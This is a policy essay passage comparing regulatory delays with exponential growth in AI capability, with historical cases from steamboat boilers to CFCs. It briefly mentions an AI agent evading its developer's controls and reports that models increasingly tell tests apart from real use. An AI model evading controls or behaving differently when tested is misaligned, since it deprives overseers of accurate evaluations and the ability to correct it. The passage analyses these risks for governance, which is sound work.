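If lawmaking takes about as long as it did forty years ago, the effect of a delay depends mainly on what the technology does in the meantime. For a quantity that doubles every T months, while a rule takes L months to make, the delay contains L/T doublings. Each doubling multiplies the quantity by two, so by the time the rule takes effect the quantity has grown by a factor of

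2^(L/T)

For example, if the delay is 24 months and the doubling time is 12 months, the quantity doubles twice and reaches four times its original size. If each doubling counts as one major change, L/T equals r × L.

The table applies the formula to delays of two and five years. The doubling times are the post-war figure for scientific publications, the two years of Moore's law, METR's original figure for AI time horizons, and the November 2026 estimate by Kinniment and colleagues.

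| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth during a two-year delay | Growth during a five-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific publications | 14 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Transistors on a chip | 2 years | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| AI time horizon, older rate | 7 months | 11 times | 380 times |
| AI time horizon, latest rate | 3.6 months | About 100 times | About 100,000 times |

The last figure is not a believable forecast. If a 27-hour horizon grew 100,000-fold, it would cover more than a thousand years of one person's full-time work, and nobody has tests anywhere near that long. The two-year figures are more realistic. In the 20 months from March 2025, the horizon of the best public models grew about 27-fold, which is between the 7-fold growth the formula gives at the older rate and the 47-fold growth it gives at the latest one.

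Small errors in the doubling time, T, have large effects because T is in the exponent. In January, METR (2026) gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. That implies growth of 23 to 113 times over a two-year delay, and 2,600 to 137,000 times over five years. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect these figures, because it leaves T unchanged.

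Growth also depends exponentially on the length of the delay, so halving the delay reduces the growth factor to its square root. At the latest rate for AI, cutting the time a rule takes from two years to one would reduce the growth over that period from a hundredfold to tenfold. For chips, the same cut would reduce it only from 2 times to 1.4, so saving a year of procedure matters much more for AI.

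### When the gap widens

Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and lawmakers take two years to finish a rule. If they draft it for chips with one million transistors, chips have two million by the time it takes effect. If they start ten years later, they draft for 32 million, and chips have 64 million when the rule takes effect. The gap has grown from one million transistors to 32 million, but in both cases the number of transistors has doubled since the draft.

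As with r × L, the proportional gap widens only if the doubling time T shrinks or the delay L gets longer. For AI time horizons, T fell from 7 months to 3.6, which raised the growth during a two-year delay from 11-fold to about 100-fold. To keep it at 11-fold, lawmakers would have had to shorten their procedure from two years to about one.

A proportional gap matters most when a rule contains a fixed number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Suppose drafters want a law to cover only exceptionally large models, so they set its threshold at ten times the largest existing run. At that growth rate, the largest run passes the threshold in about 18 months, so a law that takes two years to take effect would cover models that are no longer exceptional. It would also miss equally capable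 models, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about a ninth of the computing power.

### What the formula leaves out

A model with a 20-hour horizon is not ten times as dangerous as one with a two-hour horizon. Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person ten hours. Raising the horizon from one hour to two adds little risk of this attack, raising it from eight to 16 adds a lot, and doubling it again adds little more. A hundredfold increase could therefore add almost none of the risk or nearly all of it, depending on where it starts. The horizon is also an uneven measure of ability, as Nguyen and Fithian showed.

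Many rules concern something that stays the same as the technology grows. Whether a computer gives its owner an electric shock depends on its voltage and insulation, so a safety standard for these doesn't need rewriting when the number of transistors doubles. A law against fraud still applies when a program writes the fraudulent letter. Rules like these can remain just as suitable even when the growth factor is enormous.

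The formula also gives the size of a technology at the end of a delay, whereas people suffer the harm throughout it. With a constant hazard the cost rises in a straight line. OSHA expected its silica rule to save nearly 700 lives a year, so on that estimate ten years of delay cost about twice as many lives as five. If the harm grows with the technology, starting at h injuries a month, the total is

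h × T / ln 2 × (2^(L/T) − 1)

Suppose a product initially injures 100 people a month and the number of users doubles every year. A two-year delay in regulating it leads to about 5,200 injuries, compared with 2,400 if the number of users had stayed constant. Two-thirds of the injuries happen in the second year. However long the delay, more than half of the injuries happen during the last doubling, so finishing a rule one doubling time earlier prevents more than half of them.

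This calculation assumes that the harm stops when the rule takes effect. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how pollution controls in rich countries have usually lagged behind industry and then caught up. It counts this pattern as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage in the meantime.

### The Collingridge dilemma as two curves

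The British researcher David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

We can draw the dilemma as two curves over the life of a technology. Knowledge of its effects starts low and rises as people use it, while ease of change starts high and falls as firms invest, users form habits and other products come to depend on the technology. Good regulation needs enough of both, so the window for it opens when people know enough about the effects and closes when the technology becomes too hard to change. A government that starts work when the window opens will finish in time only if L is shorter than the window.

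Faster change narrows the window, as these invented dates show.

| | Effects clear enough | Change too costly | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pace | Year 6 | Year 14 | 8 years |
| Both curves twice as fast | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years |
| Only entrenchment twice as fast | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year |

A rule that takes five years would arrive in time only at the original pace. The bottom row is the most worrying because some effects can't be known sooner. Silicosis takes ten years or more to appear, however quickly an industry grows. If entrenchment became three times as fast, change would become too difficult before the effects were clear, leaving no window to act.

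*Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects the most extreme form of the dilemma, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks, citing decades of mostly successful environmental and safety regulation. A new kind of factory often emits a familiar pollutant, which regulators can measure and limit without understanding the factory. They have had more trouble when the way a substance causes harm was new to science, even if the substance was not. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades before chemists discovered in the 1970s that CFCs destroy ozone. The article concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does.

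This is a useful correction to the pacing problem. Regulators can know enough early about a scam written by AI because it harms people in a familiar way, but an AI agent that evades its developer's controls is a less familiar danger. The article, which predates today's large language models, also lists AI among the technologies whose names cover many different activities. A rule aimed at "AI" as a whole can easily cover too much or too little.

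A technology can also become harder to change suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, after releasing it. They therefore lose most of their ability to change such a model on the day they release it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it later, although customers who have built products on it may object.

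Many of Collingridge's suggestions aim to keep mistakes easy to correct, for example by keeping alternatives available and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. He didn't think the answer was to predict effects better. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers who cite the dilemma often neglect these suggestions. They matter for premise 4 because they would help a government that had failed to foresee the problem, and von Neumann thought such failures were normal.

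### Acting before or after the evidence

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a similar problem for AI, the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence and AI abilities advance sharply in the meantime, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used this description as part of its basis for state policy.

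Collingridge worried about late action because a technology becomes expensive to change. The evidence dilemma adds a risk that serious harm comes before the evidence does, even from a technology nobody depends on yet. The 2026 report gives a further reason against acting early, since an ineffective measure can become entrenched too. Most of OSHA's early standards, for example, have never changed.

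Evidence about AI is slow to gather, and more staff wouldn't entirely fix that. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. Summaries of the evidence also go out of date quickly. Their report covers research published before December 2025, and at the latest rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in the following year.

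*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, is more optimistic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The plan predicts few sudden jumps in ability if developers increase their inputs smoothly. Developers should therefore be able to foresee new risks and prepare for them, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else.

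Smooth progress gives a warning, but the warning gets shorter as progress gets faster. Suppose a developer notices the danger when a model's horizon is a tenth of the dangerous length. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the older rate and 12 months at the latest one. A company may be able to build a safeguard in 12 months. A legislature that needed two years would have been a month late at the older rate and would now be a year late, unless it had set an earlier trigger for acting.

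### A century of change in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this problem much further with a thought experiment in which the events of the century from 1925 happen ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

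A million-fold increase in transistors per chip is about 20 doublings, which took roughly 40 years. In the compressed century, those doublings would take four years, so T in the formula would fall from 24 months to 2.4. A rule that still took two years to make would then take effect after ten doublings, when chips had 1,024 times as many transistors as when work on the rule began, instead of twice as many.

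If lawmaking also became ten times faster, L/T would be unchanged, and the technology would still only double before the rule arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore regard uneven acceleration as the problem. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. They accept that AI advisers might help people decide faster, but not always fast enough to keep up. They don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

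The missile crisis is a weaker example than it seems. Much of it consisted of people arguing, exchanging messages and waiting for ships, so on MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account of uneven acceleration, it should still have lasted about 13 days. Technology can shorten the time for a decision, as ballistic missiles did when they cut the warning of a nuclear attack from hours to about half an hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, as believing that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. But most of the pressure in a compressed century would come from many decisions arriving together, and from how much changed during each slow procedure. The Law of the Sea convention took 21 years from the start of negotiations to entry into force. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would go through 210 years' worth of change in that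 time.

### Whether AI will cause the acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow its development. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling about every 18 years. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total would grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

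Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of those ten years. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, which assumes that training runs stop growing, AI research effort still increases by a factor of ten million, a thousand times the required increase.

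Slow experiments could make much of that margin useless. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in human trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years, less than twice as fast as before. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time. Increasing research effort a thousandfold, or even a millionfold, would not shorten that waiting.

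MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while medicine advanced slowly. AI could also design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. This is a good reply to the claim that one slow field would hold back all the others. But a century of progress concentrated in software and theory would be very different from 1925 to 2025, which also brought antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons. Governments would then have more reason to hurry with rules for cybersecurity than for new drugs.

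Computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Davidson described, is a more immediate limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much it weakens the effect of extra research labour. Developers improve models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires new methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally:

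rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Under this assumption, finding methods three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which rises to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models. On this account, AI makes researchers ten times faster but only doubles the rate at which the models improve.

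If the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, as the same assumption holds, finding new methods ten times as fast would take a hundred times the labour. AI research effort could grow that much in about a year and a half if it increases 25-fold a year, so limited computing power would delay a large acceleration but not prevent it. But the square root is only an assumption, and the extra labour will achieve less if computing power matters more than labour. AI systems doing research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a company can't increase both without limit.

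For now, the evidence fits continued acceleration in AI development. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to double with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

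This supports the beginning of MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast much better than the end. METR studied AI development at one company, mostly through tasks with clear answers. A doubling there is weak evidence that energy, medicine and manufacturing will advance ten times as fast, so a century of progress in a decade is still speculative. But even a much smaller acceleration would cause trouble for slow procedures. If transistor counts doubled every eight months instead of every 24, a threefold acceleration, they would grow about 180-fold during a five-year delay instead of less than sixfold.

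## How long earlier technologies went without rules of their own

How much harm a delay does depends on how long governments take and what happens in the meantime. Seven well-known cases give some evidence: steamboat boilers, cars, medicines, nuclear energy, recombinant DNA, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and chlorofluorocarbons. Up to four dates matter in each: the first practical use, the first public evidence of harm, the first binding rule, and the first rule with working enforcement. The last two can be many years apart.

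### Steamboats and a law that changed nothing

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson River in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion happened on 9 June 1816 near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later, a panel in Philadelphia recommended that every boat carry two safety valves, one of them locked so the crew couldn't tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the advice, and Congress did not require a locked valve until 1852.

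Alabama passed a steamboat law in 1826 and other states followed, but most boats crossed state lines. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) notes that one federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat whose route crossed the waters of ten states. An explosion in New York Harbor in 1824 led to a bill in Congress, but it died at the end of a busy session. Another explosion, which killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, led to a federal research grant. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, used the money to blow up boilers in a quarry, and by 1836 it had disproved several popular theories about why they burst.

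On 25 April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the dead range from 81 (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*) to more than 180. The U.S. Senate had already passed a steamboat bill that year, and now the House acted too. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July, ten weeks after the explosion.

The Steamboat Act of 1838 was a weak law. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars to certify the boiler. The Act did not define a sound boiler, and owners whose boats visited several districts could pick the most lenient inspector. In ten years the government brought only 18 prosecutions and won nine convictions, and six of the nine defendants convicted escaped all or part of their penalty. The Act also required iron rods or chains in place of steering ropes, which made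 boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

The 1852 Act gave inspectors a salary, made them test boilers at one and a half times their working pressure, and required licences for engineers and pilots. It also set up the board of inspectors that Pierce admires. The board met within two months and approved its first rules within a week. Little of this depended on new knowledge, since a Senate committee had recommended many of the technical requirements in 1840.

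The official count of deaths on the western rivers fell from 1,571 in the five years before the Act to 315 in the five years after it, which matches Pierce's figure of an 80% fall. Mashaw warns that the count for the earlier years came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier count would reduce the fall to about 60%.

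Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared the number of steamboat explosions with the distance people travelled. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged about 60% below the level they would have expected without the 1852 Act. But steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s, as builders improved the pumps, gauges and iron.

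Deaths still rose despite this improvement, because traffic nearly tripled between 1839 and 1852. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions on the western rivers killed an average of about 63 people a year between 1839 and 1846, and about 176 a year between 1847 and 1852. About 1,560 people died in explosions there between the two Acts. If Congress had passed a law like the 1852 one in 1838, it might have saved several hundred of them.

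### Cars and the difference between drivers and makers

The Duryea brothers built 13 cars to a single design in 1896, the first production run in the United States. In September 1899 an electric taxi fatally injured Henry Bliss in New York, the country's first recorded pedestrian death in a car accident. Connecticut set speed limits for cars in 1901, only five years after the Duryeas' production run, and states soon began to require registration and drivers' licences.

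These rules governed how people drove. Manufacturers could still build cars largely as they liked, even after researchers at Cornell University began documenting in the early 1950s how dashboards and steering columns injured people in crashes. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966.

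The Senate passed a car safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June 1966, according to *This Day In History*, and the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress records a House vote of 371 to 0 in August. President Johnson signed it on 9 September. Most of the first standards took effect in January 1968, 72 years after the Duryeas' production run.

The unanimous votes after decades of inaction fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by then, but usually only one or two at a time, so the deaths had not made a newspaper story the way Nader and the detectives did.

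Driving also became safer before most of the federal standards applied. Langlois and colleagues cite a fall of about 70% in the death rate, from 18 per hundred million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s to 5.5 in 1967. Roads, drivers, medical care and some cars improved during those years. As with steamboats, people were reducing the danger even without a federal rule for manufacturers.

Pierce (2017), in *A Comparison of the Cultures and Performance of a Modern Agency*, would put the date of effective regulation much later, since he counts only the rule that took the car safety agency almost twenty years. This seems too harsh, because the 1968 standards already required seat belts and steering columns that gave way in a crash.

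### Two medicines and two quick laws

In September 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections that people had safely taken as tablets. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity, which American law did not require it to test. Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths on 11 October, and nearly all of the 239 inspectors and chemists in the Food and Drug Administration's field force went to look for the bottles. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people, many of them children (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

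The FDA had authority to seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the sale would have been legal. President Roosevelt signed a new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports.

The bill had already spent five years in Congress, so the eight months are misleading. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's history, describes an exhibition of dangerous products that were legal at the time, including a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded a woman. Measured from the first of those injuries, the response took at least five years. The deaths in 1937 got the bill passed and strengthened its section on new drugs.

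Under the 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative on the market in West Germany since 1957. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. On 20 November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told a medical meeting that he suspected the drug of causing severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

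In the United States, FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 children born with defects caused by thalidomide. They were exposed because the 1938 drug law barely regulated trials, and the company had given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors to try on patients. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill in Congress, which grew out of hearings in 1959 on prices and advertising. The bill was losing momentum when he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than 11 months after Lenz publicly linked the drug to birth defects, and the rules on trials took effect the following February.

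The 1962 law shows that a fast response can reach well beyond the harm that prompted it. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, which had little to do with thalidomide, an effective sedative. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new drugs fell from about 46 a year before the law to about 16 in the decade after it. Critics blamed the new requirement, but comparing the two periods can't show how much of the fall the law caused or how many of the missing drugs would have been useful.

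### Nuclear energy, fast at home and slow abroad

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists in Chicago secretly ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the public learned of the technology when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act just under a year later, on 1 August 1946.

Nuclear technology was the first in this comparison to start under government ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the material for reactors and bombs in government hands, and no industry fought it because no company had a nuclear business to protect. Congress argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. Many scientists from the bomb project lobbied for civilian control, and a civilian commission took over in January 1947.

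State ownership helped much less when the state did the harm. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. Congress did not approve compensation until 1990 for uranium miners with lung disease and people with cancer who had lived downwind of bomb tests.

International agreement took far longer than the American law. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control nuclear energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and could inspect only what a country agreed to let it see. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. It came into force in March 1970, by which time five countries had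 tested a bomb. Even under the treaty, inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Recombinant DNA and IVF, two rules without a victim

In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined DNA from different sources, making what is called recombinant DNA, and got bacteria to copy it. Colleagues who heard about the work that summer worried that somebody might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and they published a letter saying so in September. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 140 researchers, along with some lawyers and journalists, then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on precautions, with stricter ones for experiments that could be more dangerous.

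The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines on 23 June 1976, less than three years after the first letter and before any known injury. The response was this quick partly because the NIH didn't need a new law and could make the precautions a condition of its grants.

The guidelines therefore bound only funded research. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, opened two months before the guidelines appeared and had no legal duty to follow them. Companies generally said they would comply voluntarily. Several bills that would have covered everyone failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all laboratories there. Asilomar's organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes off the agenda, which made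 agreement easier.

As scientists learned more, they concluded that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979. The guidelines are an example of early rules that didn't become entrenched. The scientists who had to follow them also had the evidence about the risks, and they had strong reason to ask for changes.

Britain took longer to regulate IVF, the fertilisation of an egg outside the body. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born on 25 July 1978. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry, which in 1984 proposed a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing embryos for research. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary authority the next year. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act on 1 November 1990, and licensing began in August 1991, 13 years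 after Brown's birth.

The British dispute over embryo research was more about morality than safety, so the response time can't be counted from the first evidence of harm. The long wait for a law also changed the result. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to stop embryo research, but the bill failed only because it ran out of time. In April 1990, days after doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. Whether the delay improved the law depends on one's view of embryo research, but during those years Parliament learned what the research could do.

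### CFCs and the harm nobody suspected

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators in 1928, and factories began making them around 1930. They replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if a refrigerator leaked. CFCs were neither flammable nor very toxic, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

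In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Other uses kept growing, and a treaty signed in Vienna in March 1985 required cooperation on research but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

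Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators acted before the evidence was complete. Aircraft measurements that firmly tied the Antarctic ozone loss to CFCs became public a couple of weeks after the signing.

### Comparing the waits

The table lists the cases by date of first use. It includes only national or international rules on the technology itself, so it leaves out Alabama's steamboat law and Connecticut's speed limits.

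| Case | First practical use | First public evidence of harm | First binding rule | First rule with working enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1807 | 1816 | 1838 | 1852 |
| Car design, US | 1896 | 1899 | 1966 | 1968 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1978, US spray cans | 1989, worldwide |
| Liquid sulfanilamide, US | September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 | June 1938 |
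| Nuclear energy, US | 1942 | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 |
| Nuclear weapons, worldwide | 1945 | 1945 | 1970 | 1970 |
| Thalidomide, US law | 1957 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973 | None, but public concern from 1973 | 1976, funded research only | 1976, funded research only |
| IVF, Britain | 1978 | None | 1990 | 1991 |

These dates give the following intervals.

| Case | Governance lag | Response time | From evidence to working enforcement |
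| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboat boilers, US | 31 years | 22 years | 36 years |
| Car design, US | 70 years | 67 years | 69 years |
| CFCs | 48 years | 4 years | 15 years |
| Liquid sulfanilamide, US | 10 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Nuclear energy, US | 4 years | 1 year | 17 months |
| Nuclear weapons, worldwide | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| Thalidomide, US law | 5 years | 11 months | 15 months |
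| Recombinant DNA, US | 3 years | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| IVF, Britain | 12 years | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The total delay before regulation can make CFCs and cars look like similar failures because it doesn't show how long evidence of the danger had been available. CFCs went 48 years without rules of their own, but the first evidence of their danger was published only four years before the rules came. Cars went 70 years without such rules, 67 of them after evidence of their danger had been published.

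Both intervals appear to have shortened. Technologies that came into use before 1935 went at least 31 years without a national rule, while most later ones went 12 years or less. In every case except nuclear weapons, evidence that appeared after 1930 led to a first rule within four years.

There are several reasons to doubt this trend. The list includes only technologies that eventually got rules, so it leaves out any technology from 2010 that still has none. The same problem makes recent adoption lags look short. The two medicines were new products in a field that already had a federal agency, while Congress had to create one for steamboats. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from Cornell's crash research instead of the first death would cut the response time for cars from 67 years to about 13.

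Most importantly, these cases are famous, nearly all of them are American or British, and anyone choosing them already knows how they ended. Less famous cases can look very different. In 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's paper, American government researchers recommended the silica limit that OSHA adopted 42 years later. Lead additives for petrol, which Midgley discovered before he developed CFCs, poisoned and killed refinery workers in New Jersey in 1924, but the federal government didn't order the first reductions in leaded petrol until 1973. Adding these two cases would remove most of the apparent improvement in response times.

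The seven cases are therefore poor evidence that governments have become quicker. They are somewhat better evidence that governments have not become steadily slower, since Congress took 22 years to respond to exploding boilers and less than a year to respond to thalidomide.

### When the first rule was too weak

A technology's first rule formally ends its time without regulation, but the harm can continue. The 1838 steamboat law is the clearest example, and in one respect it may have made things worse. It treated every explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, and officials told Congress that this had driven responsible owners out of the business.

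The Montreal Protocol was also too weak at first. Even if every country had complied, halving CFC production would have left chlorine in the stratosphere rising for decades. But the treaty required its members to review the controls regularly in light of new science. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date up to 1996. The first of these changes came within three years of the treaty, whereas Congress took 14 years to repair its first steamboat law.

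How long a government takes to correct a weak rule can matter as much as how long it takes to make one. If Congress had replaced the steamboat law in 1841 with something like the 1852 Act, the response time would still have been 22 years, but far fewer people would have died.

### What made some responses faster

The usual explanation for a fast response is a visible disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. White similarly argues that Americans accepted steamboat regulation solely because they feared a sudden and random death, not because they had changed their minds about government.

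Disasters clearly helped bring about the laws of 1838, 1938 and 1962. But steamboats had been exploding for 22 years by 1838, and the explosions of 1824 and 1830 produced no safety law. Historians who start from laws and look backwards will nearly always find a disaster, but they miss the disasters that led to no law. Recombinant DNA got its guidelines within three years without any disaster.

When a technology has few producers, their resistance seems to delay rules, but rules seem to come faster once the producers accept them. Having few producers might make regulation easier because an agency has fewer firms to watch and the firms have fewer rivals who might cheat. Steamboats had many owners, while a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. A treaty became much easier to reach when DuPont accepted international limits in 1986. But the three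 companies that dominated the American car market resisted rules on design for decades.

Governments have done better at regulating technologies they owned or funded, at least within their own borders. The American government could regulate nuclear energy within a year because it owned the industry, and the NIH could regulate recombinant DNA without Congress because it paid for much of the research. But the Atomic Energy Commission was slow to protect people from its own activities, the NIH had no authority over private companies, and owning a nuclear industry at home gave a government no authority over other countries' programmes.

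CFCs offer the best test of whether having a substitute affects how soon rules arrive, because the chemical and the evidence were the same for every use. Spray cans could use pumps or other gases instead, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them within four years. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no good replacement, and limits on those uses took about 15 years. But companies partly controlled whether substitutes were available. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and stepped it up when rules seemed close. So weak regulation can cause a lack of substitutes as well as result from it.

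Scientists warned of the dangers in several of these cases, with mixed results. They were most successful with recombinant DNA, where they could halt the dangerous experiments themselves. Molina and Rowland were warning about someone else's product, and its makers disputed their work for years. The Franklin Institute explained boiler explosions in 1836, but the government did not print the institute's findings in large numbers until 1849. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, but sales continued for decades.

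Doubts about the government's powers may explain some of the delay. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) considers them the most serious obstacle to a steamboat law. Mashaw is sceptical because another historian who studied the debates found that nobody in either house had questioned whether the 1838 and 1852 laws were constitutional. The debates support Mashaw's view, although doubts could have discouraged members from introducing a bill at all.

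Each of the quickest responses also came when somebody already had a proposal or the power to act without a new law. The Senate had passed its steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, the drug bill was five years old when people began dying in 1937, and Kefauver had held hearings for years before the news about thalidomide. In Britain, the Warnock inquiry proposed a ban on commercial surrogacy agencies in July 1984. The following January a woman gave birth under a paid arrangement, causing an uproar, and Parliament passed a ban in July 1985. The rest of Warnock's proposals took another five years, so a ready proposal isn't enough without some pressure to pass it.

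After the thalidomide disaster, the countries with more victims took longer to change their drug laws, the opposite of what one might expect. The United States had relatively few victims but already had a bill in Congress, and it changed its law within 11 months. Kefauver had begun that bill to lower drug prices, without foreseeing the harm that got it passed. Britain had hundreds of victims but no such bill. It started a voluntary scheme for checking new drugs in 1964 and passed its Medicines Act in 1968. West Germany had the most victims and did not adopt a full system of drug approval until 1976. Three countries are too few to prove that having a bill ready made the difference, especially since their legislatures and drug industries also differed.

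## What changed in AI while its rules were being written

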